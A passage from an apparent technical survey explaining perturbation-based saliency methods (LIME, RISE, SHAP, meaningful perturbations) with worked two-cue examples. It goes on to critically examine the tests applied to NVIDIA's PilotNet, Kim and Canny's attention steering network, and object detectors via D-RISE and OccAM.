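Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoided this restriction by covering scattered regions at random. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For an image it works as follows:

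1. Divide the image into superpixels, irregular regions of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Choose at random how many superpixels to keep and which ones, and turn the rest grey.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record its score. Repeat many times.
4. Weight each altered image by its similarity to the original, using exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the two images and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
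5. Select a limited number of superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which of these superpixels are visible. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The weights in step 4 can change the coefficients considerably. If the fit includes each of the four combinations of the two cues once and skips the Lasso step, equal weights give each cue a coefficient of 0.4 on each model. If the weight halves with each covered cue, the coefficients become 0.27 on the "either" model and 0.53 on the "both" model. If the image with both cues covered has zero weight, they become 0 and 0.8, exactly as in occlusion.

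Covert and colleagues proved more generally that, without Lasso or any other penalty on the coefficients, LIME's linear fit reproduces occlusion under one set of weights and Shapley values under another. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value from voting theory, which is the average score over all combinations that include a feature minus the average over all that leave it out. Because σ affects the weights, changing it partly changes what the map measures.

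A linear model cannot match either of the two-cue models exactly. The true score for the full image is 0.9 under both, but with equal weights the linear model predicts 1.1 under the "either" model and 0.7 under the "both" model. Every prediction is off by 0.2 under both models, so an overall measure of fit would be identical, and only the directions of the errors differ. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may fail where the classifier is strongly nonlinear, and suggest reporting how well it fits. That would alert users to the problem under both models, but they could not tell from the fit which one the classifier resembles.

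They also give an example that no choice of superpixels can handle. A model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which turning parts of it grey does not test properly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. One source of uncertainty is the random sampling of masks, and running LIME again with different masks shows how much sampling alone changes the map.

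### Learned masks

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi took another route in 2017 with "meaningful perturbations". Instead of scoring regions that the user has chosen beforehand, the method searches for a small region whose removal lowers the score as much as possible. It removes pixels by blurring them:

1. Create a mask that gives each location a value between 0, for no blur, and 1, for full blur.
2. Blur the image accordingly and run the classifier.
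3. Add up the class score, a penalty for the total amount of blur, and a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring values of the mask.
4. Adjust the mask to reduce this sum, and repeat until it settles. The final mask is the map.

The blur penalty stops the method from blurring everything. The smoothness penalty discourages masks made of scattered pixels, which might lower the score by triggering errors in the network. In practice step 4 uses gradients, so unlike occlusion, the method can't be used on a model that outsiders can only query.

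A simplified version of the method must keep or remove each cue completely, and it minimizes the model's score plus a penalty of 0.3 per removed cue. On the "either" model, removing both cues gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, lower than the 0.9 for removing nothing or the 1.2 for removing one. The mask therefore covers both cues and reveals the redundancy that occlusion missed. On the "both" model, removing one cue gives 0.4 and removing both gives 0.7, so the mask covers only one cue, chosen arbitrarily, although the score depends equally on the other.

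Other methods in Covert and colleagues' survey fill this gap by reversing the search, looking for a small region that is enough for a high score on its own. With the same penalty, this search keeps one cue on the "either" model, where the removal search deletes two, and keeps two cues on the "both" model, where the removal search deletes one. Running the two searches together would therefore tell the models apart.

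The result depends on the penalty. At 0.5 per cue instead of 0.3, removing both cues from the "either" model gives 1.1, more than the 0.9 for leaving the image alone, so the mask stays empty. Fong and colleagues' later method, extremal perturbations, fixes the area of the mask in advance, so the user must choose an area instead of a penalty. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring does not fully remove a large, smooth object such as a mountain.

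### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no gradients and fits no linear model. It covers random parts of the image and averages the scores. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) lists its three settings: the number of masks, the chance that a cell stays visible and the fineness of the grid. A typical map uses a grid of 7 by 7 cells and a chance of one half:

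1. For each cell, choose at random whether it is visible (1) or covered (0).
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image. Interpolate between cells, so that the mask has soft edges.
3. Shift the mask by a random distance and crop it to the image.
4. Multiply the image by the mask and run the classifier.
5. Repeat thousands of times. Each pixel's attribution is the average score over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each.

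The random shifts vary the borders between cells, so the map has finer detail than a fixed grid of 49 cells would allow.

RISE attributions need to be compared with the rest of the map, because zero does not mean "no effect". With hard-edged masks and a one-half chance that each region is visible, a cue gets 0.9 on the "either" model, since the score is 0.9 whenever that cue is visible, and 0.5 on the "both" model. A patch of empty sky that neither model uses would get 0.7 and 0.3. The cue is 0.2 above the sky in both cases, so the two maps would look the same if their colours were scaled separately.

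RISE's results also depend on the chance that each part of the image stays visible. If that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, few masks cover both cues, and the average score with a cue visible exceeds the average with it covered by 0.08 on the "either" model and 0.72 on the "both" model. These differences are close to occlusion's values of 0 and 0.8, so a user worried about redundant cues should cover a good part of the image.

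Petsiuk and colleagues warn that RISE takes a lot of computation and sometimes gives noisy maps, especially when objects vary in size. A rough calculation on the "either" model shows why RISE needs so many masks. With 4,000 masks, about 2,000 leave any given region visible, and chance typically moves the region's average score by about 0.008. With 50 masks, chance typically moves it by about 0.07, a third of the difference between the average scores of a cue and the sky.

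The RISE paper also tested how often a map's brightest point fell on the labelled object. RISE beat every method compared that uses the network's internals on VGG-16, and came close to the best on ResNet-50. These are good results for finding objects, but they do not measure faithfulness.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to many kinds of machine-learning model in 2017 under the name SHAP. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the features could be added:

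φ(*i*) = the average over all orders of [*v*(features before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(features before *i*)].

Two cues can be added in only two orders. In the "either" model, *a* adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. In the "both" model, *a* adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, which also averages to 0.4. By symmetry, *b* gets 0.4 in both models.

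Many researchers prefer Shapley values because they are the only attributions with four properties:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the score with every feature and the score with none.
- Two features that always make the same contribution get the same attribution.
- A feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- If a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

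Occlusion has the last three properties but lacks the first, as its totals of 0 and 1.6 show. The Banzhaf value also lacks the first, but this shows only with three or more cues. If any one of three cues is enough to raise the score by 0.8, each has a Shapley value of 0.27 and a Banzhaf value of 0.2, so the Banzhaf values add up to 0.6 rather than 0.8.

An exact calculation needs every possible combination of features, so users estimate the average from a sample of orders:

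1. Divide the image into regions and cover them all.
2. Put the regions in a random order.
3. Uncover them one at a time, running the model after each and crediting the region with the change in score.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each region's credits.

With 49 regions, 100 orders take about 4,900 runs. A single order would give cue *a* either 0 or 0.8, and averaging over 100 orders leaves a typical error of about 0.04. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead fits a linear model, as LIME does, with weights that give Shapley values if the fit includes every combination. Its standard software replaces missing features with values from other examples, without checking that they suit the features still visible.

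The table places all six methods in Covert and colleagues' framework and gives each method's results on the two models, with the settings above. "Sky" is a region the model does not use.

| Method | Removal | Summary | "Either" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Constant fill | Remove one region | 0 | 0.8 |
| Prediction difference analysis | Draws that suit the border | Remove one region | 0 | 3.2 (log odds) |
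| LIME, weight halving | Grey | Linear fit | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Meaningful perturbations | Blur | Small region that lowers the score | Covers both | Covers one |
| RISE | Constant fill | Average when visible | 0.2 above sky | 0.2 above sky |
| SHAP | Values from other examples | Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Shapley values detect the redundant cues that occlusion misses, but they assign each cue 0.4 in the "either" and "both" models alike. They also assign each cue 0.4 in a third model, 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*, where the cues contribute independently. Occlusion gives 0, 0.8 and 0.4 for these three models, so it can distinguish them if the user already knows that both cues matter. Someone deciding whether a model will still work when a dog's face is out of view needs this distinction.

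Researchers have developed interaction indices to recover it. The simplest takes the score with both cues, subtracts the score with each cue alone, and adds the score with neither. This gives −0.8 for "either", 0.8 for "both" and 0 for the third model. However, there are many values to compute and read, since 49 regions form 1,176 pairs. Shapley-type attributions also have proven limits on what they can establish, even when they are computed exactly.

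### Is occlusion an estimate of the Shapley value?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which compares attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions, calls occlusion "a single-coalition Shapley estimate", where a coalition is a set of visible features. Occlusion measures what a patch adds when everything else is already visible. This is one of the contributions averaged in the patch's Shapley value, and with 49 regions it has a weight of 1/49.

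The paper adds that the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside it. The two-cue models contradict this. Suppose *a* and *b* appear independently across photographs. Occlusion still gives 0 or 0.8 for the photograph in question, while the Shapley value is 0.4. The paper's running example, a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, has the same problem. The paper reports a Shapley value of one half for each feature, but its occlusion formula gives 1 for each.

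Occlusion equals the Shapley value if the score is the sum of one part that depends only on the patch and another that depends only on the rest of the image, as in 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*. The patch then adds the same amount whatever else is visible. Image classifiers rarely behave like this, since they combine features in every layer.

Independence does matter for the choice of fill. When features are independent, drawing replacements from other images gives the same average score as drawing ones that suit the visible surroundings. The paper may be referring to this. But occlusion uses one constant fill instead of averaging over many draws. Covert and colleagues note that replacing features with their average value requires a linear model as well as independent features.

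### Which choices matter most

Published methods differ in several choices at once, so comparing whole methods does not show which choice produced a better map. To separate the effects of these choices, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested more than 300 combinations of them in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), and took nearly a billion runs.

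They graded each map with a two-way version of the deletion test. They covered the photograph in ten steps, once starting with the lowest-ranked pixels and once with the highest-ranked. The grade is the average class probability in the first run minus the average in the second, as a percentage, so higher is better.

In their results below, the column headings refer only to the formula that turns scores into attributions. The prediction difference analysis (PDA) column, for example, uses the average fall in the score when a region is covered, but not Zintgraf and colleagues' method of filling the covered region.

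| Regions covered | Runs per image | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All but one | Up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random half | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random half | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

The largest gains came from covering many regions together at random and from running the model more often. When every run covers just one region, all the formulas rank the regions identically, because each region has only one result. With random masks, the choice of formula made a large difference only with 50 runs, where the linear fits behind LIME and SHAP did much worse than plain averages. This is probably because the fits must estimate 50 numbers, one for each of the 49 regions plus a constant, which leaves no extra runs to average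 out the noise. The formula also mattered under another sampling scheme, not shown in the table, which starts with images that have very few regions covered or very few visible. With 400 such runs, the grades ranged from 9.0 for PDA to 17.3 for SHAP.

The other improvements were smaller but consistent. Superpixels worked better than a square grid, and giving each pixel its own attribution by blending those of the regions around it, as RISE's soft masks allow, also helped. Together, these changes raised the average grade by 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the formula. Averaged over all the sampling schemes, the four formulas' grades differed by at most 1.4 points under any one combination of regions and blending.

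These results are strong evidence against crediting a method's performance to its formula alone, but they cover only part of the field. Pihlgren and Främling left out learned masks and used neither LIME's similarity weights nor its Lasso step. They also covered pixels with an average colour both when making the maps and when grading them, which may favour maps that suit that fill. The grade depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so halving every attribution would leave it unchanged. Two formulas can therefore get nearly the same grade but give different values for how much a region contributed.

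## Two steering networks tested by altering the camera image

A steering network outputs a number instead of a label, so an investigator can alter part of the image and measure how far and in which direction the steering changes. Two groups tested such networks this way in 2017. Researchers at NVIDIA shifted parts of the camera image sideways, and Jinkyu Kim and John Canny at the University of California, Berkeley, blacked parts out.

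### PilotNet

NVIDIA's network, later named PilotNet, learned to steer by imitating human drivers. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) recorded about 72 hours of driving and paired video frames with the driver's steering command at that moment. They expressed the command as 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn in metres. A turn with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02, and a straight road gives 0, whereas *r* would be infinite. Left turns are negative and right turns are positive.

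The network has a fixed image-normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. The training data had no labels for lane markings or other cars. Training adjusted about 250,000 parameters to reduce the squared difference between the network's steering command and the driver's.

People usually keep a car near the middle of its lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. The PilotNet team therefore added training images that imitated a car out of position, each paired with a command that would bring it back within two seconds. At first, the team imitated a car pointing the wrong way by moving all the pixels left or right by the same amount (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*). PilotNet had therefore been trained on sideways shifts before anyone used them to test it.

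On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

### How VisualBackProp makes a map

The team wanted a map that could keep up with a moving car. PilotNet processed 30 frames a second, and its early input was 209 pixels wide and 65 high. Occlusion with a 32-pixel square and a stride of 16 would take about 36 extra runs per frame, or more than 1,000 a second. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, proposed a cheaper method that uses only the activations from the original run:

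1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which gives one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid below it, by spreading each value over the positions that its filter covered. Every weight in this step is 1.
3. Multiply the two grids position by position.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next grid down, and continue until the result is the size of the input image.
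5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

The multiplication keeps a region bright only if its activations are high in every layer. If a lane marking has an average activation of 0.4 in a shallow layer and 0.5 in a deep one, while a tree has 0.8 and 0.1, the products are 0.20 and 0.08. The marking is brighter even though the tree's activation in the shallow layer is twice as high. The deep layers mostly determine which regions are bright, and the shallow layers add fine detail. On another steering network, computing a map took 2.0 milliseconds on average, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

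VisualBackProp leaves the image unchanged, so it is not a perturbation method. It also doesn't use the steering command, because its calculation starts at the last convolutional layer, before the fully connected layers that turn features into a command. Reversing the signs of the weights and bias in the final layer would make the car steer left where it had steered right, but the map would stay the same. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) raises the same objection, that a method which ignores the fully connected layers may not find the region that contributes to the output. A deconvnet user can choose which activation to project, but VisualBackProp doesn't offer that choice, so a network that controlled both steering and speed would get the same map for both.

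The mathematical case for the method also stops at the last convolutional layer. Bojarski and colleagues define a pixel's contribution to that layer by following every path from the pixel through the network:

contribution = pixel value × the sum over all paths of the product of *w* × *a* / (*a* + *b*) along the path.

*w* is the weight of a connection, *a* is the activation of the unit it leads to, and *b* is the bias that the unit subtracts. VisualBackProp computes the same sum with *a* alone in place of *w* × *a* / (*a* + *b*), so it leaves out the weights, including their signs. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small when the filters are small, because fewer paths then lead from each pixel. This argument is weak, because fewer paths do not make the weights along them similar.

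They compared their maps by eye with those from layer-wise relevance propagation, noting that no standard quantitative measure existed. Other researchers soon adopted the method. In *Deep Steering* (2017), for example, the maps for another steering network highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and the outline of a valley.

### The shift test

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, applied VisualBackProp to PilotNet. The resulting maps highlighted lane lines, the lower parts of parked cars and the grass at the edge of a road, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed the training data contained no such vehicle.

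These maps are plausible, but they do not show that the highlighted objects affect the steering. The researchers tested that by moving parts of the image:

1. Select every pixel whose value in the map is above a threshold.
2. Extend the selection by 30 pixels, an operation called dilation.
3. Shift the selected pixels left or right, keep the others in place, and record the steering command.
4. Shift the other pixels instead and keep the selected ones in place.
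5. Shift the whole image for comparison.

Shifting the selected pixels changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, and the change was proportional to the distance shifted. Shifting the other pixels had a much smaller effect.

Shifts suit PilotNet better than grey squares. Whole-image shifts resembled some of its training images, so the network had learned a definite response to them. Moving a cue can also reveal an influence that covering it would miss because the network can steer by another cue. If a lane line moves 10 pixels to the right and the grass verge stays in place, the two cues imply different steering angles, and the change in steering indicates how much each cue affects it.

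The proportional response is the strongest part of the result. If the altered images had merely disrupted the network, the steering would probably not have moved steadily further with each extra pixel, or almost as far as it did for the whole image.

### Area, frames and cut edges

The main weakness is the size of the selected region. The researchers say they chose 30 pixels by experiment, to allow for the wide area that affects each unit in the deeper layers. This matches the design of PilotNet, whose convolutional filters are 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 pixels wide, with strides of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A unit in the fifth layer therefore receives input from a window 61 pixels wide, or 30 pixels on either side of its centre.

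But 30 pixels is nearly half the height of the image, which is only 65 pixels high. If the researchers dilated the map equally in all directions at that resolution, one bright pixel in the middle would grow into a square of 61 by 61 pixels and cover 27 per cent of the image. Two upright lines 100 pixels apart would cover 58 per cent. These shares would be smaller if the researchers used a larger version of the image.

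Bojarski and colleagues report neither the threshold nor the area of the selected region. If the region covered most of the frame, they were comparing a shift of nearly the whole picture with a shift of what was left, and a much less accurate map could have produced a similar result. Had they shifted randomly placed regions of the same area and found that the steering changed much less, the result would be good evidence that the map is accurate.

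The plot shows the median change over 200 images, a number given only in its heading. NVIDIA sampled its training video at 10 frames a second, so 200 images would amount to 20 seconds of driving. The researchers don't say how they chose the images.

A median also does not show unusual frames. Shifting the background could have changed the steering sharply in 99 of the 200 images while the median stayed small. The median could also be near zero if the steering changed sharply to the left in some frames and to the right in others. A car that steers correctly in most frames can still leave the road because of a few bad ones.

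PilotNet may also have responded to some of the cuts as if they were road edges. When a region moves 10 pixels to the right, it covers a strip of background on one side and leaves a gap on the other, and the researchers don't say how they filled the gap. The selected region is an enlarged outline of things such as lane lines, so many of the cuts probably run alongside those lines.

Both partial shifts produce cuts in the image, so the cuts alone do not easily explain why one shift had a much larger effect. But the cuts may still have affected the two results differently. If the researchers pasted the selected region on top both times, its outline moved in one condition and stayed still in the other. Shifting random regions would help here too, because those regions would also have cut edges.

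The test also moves all the highlighted objects together, so it cannot show that each one matters. The lane lines could account for the whole effect while the bushes and the construction vehicle have no effect. Bojarski and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PilotNet learned to recognise bushes along the road and unusual kinds of vehicle. They would have had to move those objects separately to support that conclusion.

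### Kim and Canny's causal filter

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested highlighted regions one at a time. Its network has five convolutional layers like PilotNet's, followed by an attention mechanism. The network divides an image of 160 by 80 pixels into a grid of 20 by 10 cells, calculates a weight for each cell, and multiplies the cell's features by that weight. The 200 weights add up to 1. The network then computes the steering from the weighted features, using a component that carries information from one frame to the next.

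The weights can serve as an attribution map, but Kim and Canny expected this map to highlight too much. The network may give weight to foliage where road signs often appear, for instance, and then find nothing there that affects the steering. They therefore filtered the map:

1. Enlarge the grid of attention weights to the size of the image and smooth it.
2. Draw 500 random points, called particles, with more of them where the attention is high.
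3. Group points that are close together in the image and in time, using a clustering algorithm that discards isolated points.
4. Draw a convex hull around each cluster in each frame. This is the shape that a rubber band would take if stretched around the points.
5. Set the pixels inside the hull to zero, run the network again, and measure how much the steering error increases.
6. Remove the cluster from the map if it has no causal effect.

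Step 5 is a form of occlusion sensitivity, with a fitted shape instead of a square and steering error instead of a class score.

The three datasets together contain more than 1.2 million frames, or about 16 hours of driving in California. HCE is a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley. The errors below are the average differences, in degrees, between the network's steering angle and the human driver's on test data. Kim and Canny tested three settings of their attention network, so the table gives a range for it.

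| Collection | Frames | Hours | Error without attention | Error with attention | Regions with no causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 522,434 | 7 | 2.54° | 2.44° to 2.56° | 62% |
| HCE | 80,180 | 1 | 1.27° | 1.18° to 1.25° | 58% |
| Udacity | 650,690 | 8 | 4.12° | 4.15° to 4.19° | Not reported |

Adding attention hardly changed the accuracy. All the networks did much worse on test data than on their training data, where the errors were between 0.2 and 0.6 degrees.

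### Attention weights or pixels?

Kim and Canny describe step 5 in two conflicting ways. They write in the introduction that they set a region's attention weights to zero, but in the method section that they set the pixels of the input image to zero. The published conference version contains the same conflict. They most likely blacked out the pixels, because the method section gives the procedure step by step and the convex hulls it describes are outlines on the image, not on the attention grid.

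Setting a cell's attention weight to zero tests something different from blacking out pixels. Zeroing the weight removes that cell's features from the steering calculation without changing the other cells' features in that frame. A black patch also changes the features of cells around it, because each cell receives input from a window of up to 61 by 61 pixels, or 29 per cent of the image. The network then recalculates all 200 attention weights. The patch also makes the image unlike those the network was trained on.

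### Regions with no effect

Kim and Canny call the regions that they removed "spurious" because these received attention but made no difference to the steering. The term here does not refer to shortcuts, which would affect the output. Their results suggest that an attention map alone is a poor guide to what affects the steering, since well over half of its regions in the two collections had no effect.

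The exact share is less certain because Kim and Canny don't report how large an increase in error counted as a causal effect, and more regions would count as spurious under a stricter cut-off. The measure can also miss real effects. Suppose the human driver steered at 10 degrees and the network at 12. If blacking out a region changes the network's output to 8 degrees, the region affected the steering by 4 degrees, but the error is 2 degrees before and after.

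If the output changes to 10 degrees instead, the error falls to zero. A filter that requires an increase in error would remove this region from the map, even though the region had pulled the steering away from the driver's choice. Engineers would particularly want to see such a region. Comparing the two outputs directly would avoid both problems.

Like ordinary occlusion, the filter can miss redundant cues. It might remove both lane lines if either one is enough to steer by, which would make the reported shares too high. Disruption from the black patch would make the shares too low. Nobody can tell which error is larger without further tests.

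*Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes Kim and Canny's maps as showing which pixels have "a true causal impact" on the prediction. This claim is too strong even for the regions that passed the filter, because the black patch itself may have caused some of the added error.

### From recorded frames to driving

Both tests measure a network's output on recorded video, whereas on the road each steering command also affects what the camera sees next. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour with a heading error of 1 degree drifts sideways by about half a metre every second. The network must then steer from a position the human driver may never have been in.

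In a review of explainability for vision-based driving, Zablocki (2021) points out that performance on a test set does not perfectly represent real driving. In the racing study *DeepRacing* (2020), for example, a network with PilotNet's design was trained to predict steering and throttle from single images, and it performed very poorly once its outputs controlled the car. Kim and Canny report no driving tests, and they trained their network without NVIDIA's shifted and rotated images.

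NVIDIA tested PilotNet on the road, and those road tests are better evidence of how it drives than the shift test is. The team also tested new versions in a simulator that altered recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from a different position. The simulator treated the world as flat, so it distorted lampposts and other upright objects. The road tests exposed a problem in mid-2019, when the car became less stable even as its simulator scores kept rising. Bojarski and colleagues worked out that the networks had learned a shortcut, using the distortions to follow the recorded driver's path instead of steering by the road.

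They then designed a test for this. A person drove the same motorway twice, first near the left edge of a lane and then near the right edge. A network that steers by the road should take the same line in the simulator whichever recording it gets, but one that uses the distortions will move towards the human driver's line. The score is

½ × |(*n*ₗ − *m*) / *h*ₗ + (*n*ᵣ − *m*) / *h*ᵣ| × 100%,

where *n*ₗ and *n*ᵣ are the network's average distances from the lane centre on the left and right recordings, *h*ₗ and *h*ᵣ are the human driver's, and *m* is the average of *n*ₗ and *n*ᵣ. Distances to the left are positive and distances to the right are negative. If the person drove 0.4 metres to either side and the network follows by 0.2 metres each time, the score is 50 per cent.

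Networks trained to copy the human path often scored above 50 per cent. Those trained to follow lane centres marked by people scored below 5 per cent and drove very well on the road.

The car's monitor displayed VisualBackProp maps, but Bojarski and colleagues do not credit the maps with this discovery. They first suspected a problem when networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator where the recorded driver had changed lanes. Some of the distortions were too subtle for people to see, so even an accurate map might have looked normal. The shift test could also have missed the problem, since moving a region moves any distortions inside it.

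The shift test and the causal filter examined only steering, so they did not show whether a car would stop for a pedestrian. In NVIDIA's first test car, a separate cruise-control system managed the speed. Later researchers tested braking decisions by removing objects from the scene.

### Later designs

By mid-2020, PilotNet no longer output a single steering command. The same steering angle can produce different paths depending on the car and the road surface, and one angle does not show where the car will go next. The new PilotNet still processed camera images with one network, but it output lane boundaries and seven possible trajectories, including lane changes and forks in the road. A separate controller steered the car along the chosen trajectory. The average distance between human takeovers on highways had risen from about 10 kilometres to about 500. NVIDIA kept the saliency map in the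 car's monitor.

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) also moved away from Kim's 2017 design, generating written explanations and aligning them with the attention of the network that controlled the car. One explanation was that the car was driving forward "because there are no other cars in its lane". Blacking out pixels is a poor test of this reason because it concerns something absent from the image. Adding a car to the lane would test it more directly.

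Kim and Bansal (2020), of the self-driving company Waymo, wrote in *Attentional Bottleneck* that textual explanations often justify a decision after the fact. They also found that adding ordinary visual attention to Waymo's driving model produced vague attention maps and made the model less accurate. The model took drawings of the scene from above as input, rather than camera images, with roads, traffic lights and moving objects in separate layers. Other software made these drawings after detecting the objects around the car. An investigator can delete one vehicle from such a drawing without leaving a hole, as deleting it from a photograph would.

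## Object detectors and braking decisions tested by removal

Scene drawings like Waymo's depend on an object detector, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. The detector can therefore miss a cyclist, label one as a pedestrian or put the box in the wrong place. Researchers have adapted perturbation methods to detectors and have also removed whole road users from a scene to see whether a driving model changes its decision.

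### Matching boxes in camera images

A classifier gives one score for "dog" before masking and one after, so occlusion can subtract one from the other. Detectors such as YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN produce many candidate boxes, then discard the weak ones and near-duplicates. Covering part of the image can move some boxes and remove others, so measuring a change requires a rule for deciding which new box corresponds to the old one. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that without such a rule, LIME and RISE can run on a detector but explain only its labels, not its box positions.

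Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, supplied a rule. Their method, D-RISE, keeps the random masks of RISE but replaces the class score with a similarity between two boxes:

similarity = overlap × class agreement × objectness.

Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class agreement is the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is 1 when the probabilities are identical. Objectness is the detector's probability that the new box contains an object of any kind, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that do not compute it. The method works as follows:

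1. Choose the box to explain.
2. Cover random parts of the image and run the detector.
3. Compare the chosen box with every new candidate and keep the highest similarity.
4. Repeat with 5,000 masks and add the masks together, each weighted by its similarity.

Suppose the chosen box contains a pedestrian. On one masked image, the best candidate has an overlap of 0.8, a class agreement of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, so the mask gets a weight of 0.50, the product of the three. A box around another pedestrian across the street has no overlap and scores 0, however confident the detector is. D-RISE can therefore make separate maps for two people in one photograph. Grad-CAM applied to YOLOv3 instead highlighted all objects of similar classes.

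Multiplying the three factors makes it unclear which one changed. An overlap of 0.5 with perfect class agreement gives the same similarity as a perfect overlap with a class agreement of 0.5. Keeping only the highest similarity can also match the wrong object. If a mask hides one pedestrian in a crowd, a neighbour's overlapping box may still score fairly well, and the map will understate the effect of hiding that pedestrian.

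The chosen box doesn't have to come from the detector, so D-RISE can also examine objects that the detector missed. The map for an undetected backpack highlighted the straps. Masks that left the straps visible must have produced candidates closer to the backpack's true box, which suggests that some evidence for the backpack was present in the detector but was lost at a later stage.

On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the brightest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the object's outline for 85 per cent of YOLOv3's detections, compared with 52 per cent for gradient maps. The two methods scored almost the same on the deletion test, with areas of 0.044 for D-RISE and 0.046 for gradients. D-RISE did better on insertion, at 0.56 against 0.46. But both tests measured the combined similarity, which D-RISE is designed to explain, while the gradient maps explained only a class probability.

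A planted shortcut gives better evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images with a coloured dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they moved the dot onto plain background, the detector reported a hydrant there and the saliency map highlighted the dot. When they put the dot inside the true box, the detector drew a narrower box, so the shortcut affected position as well as class.

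In another test image, the detector labelled the hydrant a bottle. The paper's main text attributes the error to the hydrant's bottle-like top, but a caption attributes it to the dot. Nobody had planted this error, so there was no known cause against which to check either explanation.

### Removing lidar points

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each returning pulse gives a point with three coordinates and a reflectance value, and together the points form a point cloud. In *OccAM's Laser*, Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) explain lidar detectors by deleting points. Their method, OccAM, needs no fill to replace the deleted points because a point cloud can contain any number of points.

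Points become sparser with distance because the laser rays spread out. At distance *r*, the gap between neighbouring rays is *r* × tan(α), where α is the angle between them. The gap grows horizontally and vertically, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter as many points on a surface of the same size. OccAM groups points into 20-centimetre cubes called voxels. On average, a car 10 metres away occupies about four times as many voxels as one 50 metres away.

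Uniform sampling fails because no single sampling rate works for both a near car and a far one. Suppose the near car occupies 400 voxels and the far car 100, and the detector needs about 30 to find a car. If each run keeps 15 per cent of the voxels, the near car has about 60 left and the far car about 15. The detector finds the near car in almost every run and the far car in almost none. The result hardly depends on which voxels remain, so the runs give little information about which points matter.

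OccAM instead keeps a voxel with probability

*P*(*r*) = λ / ρ(*r*),

where ρ(*r*) is the typical density of occupied voxels at distance *r*, and λ sets how much of the cloud remains overall. Schinagl and colleagues estimate ρ once for each dataset, by fitting a quadratic curve to 1/ρ. In the example, probabilities of 7.5 per cent for the near car and 30 per cent for the far one would leave about 30 voxels on each, so the detector would sometimes find each car and sometimes miss it. In their experiments, λ was set so that *P* was 15 per cent at 25 metres. The average similarity then stayed nearly constant with distance, whereas with a fixed probability it varied strongly.

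The correction works for typical objects, but a nearby car has few points if it is mostly hidden behind another. Schinagl and colleagues recommend adjusting λ for such cases.

The full procedure is:

1. Rotate and shift the voxel grid at random.
2. Keep or delete all the points in each voxel together, using *P*(*r*).
3. Run the detector on the remaining points.
4. Compare the original box with every new box and keep the highest similarity.
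5. Repeat 3,000 times. A point's attribution is the average similarity over the runs that kept it.

Moving the grid lets the method separate points that share a voxel in one run. Analyzing one point cloud with PointPillars, a widely used detector, took about 50 seconds.

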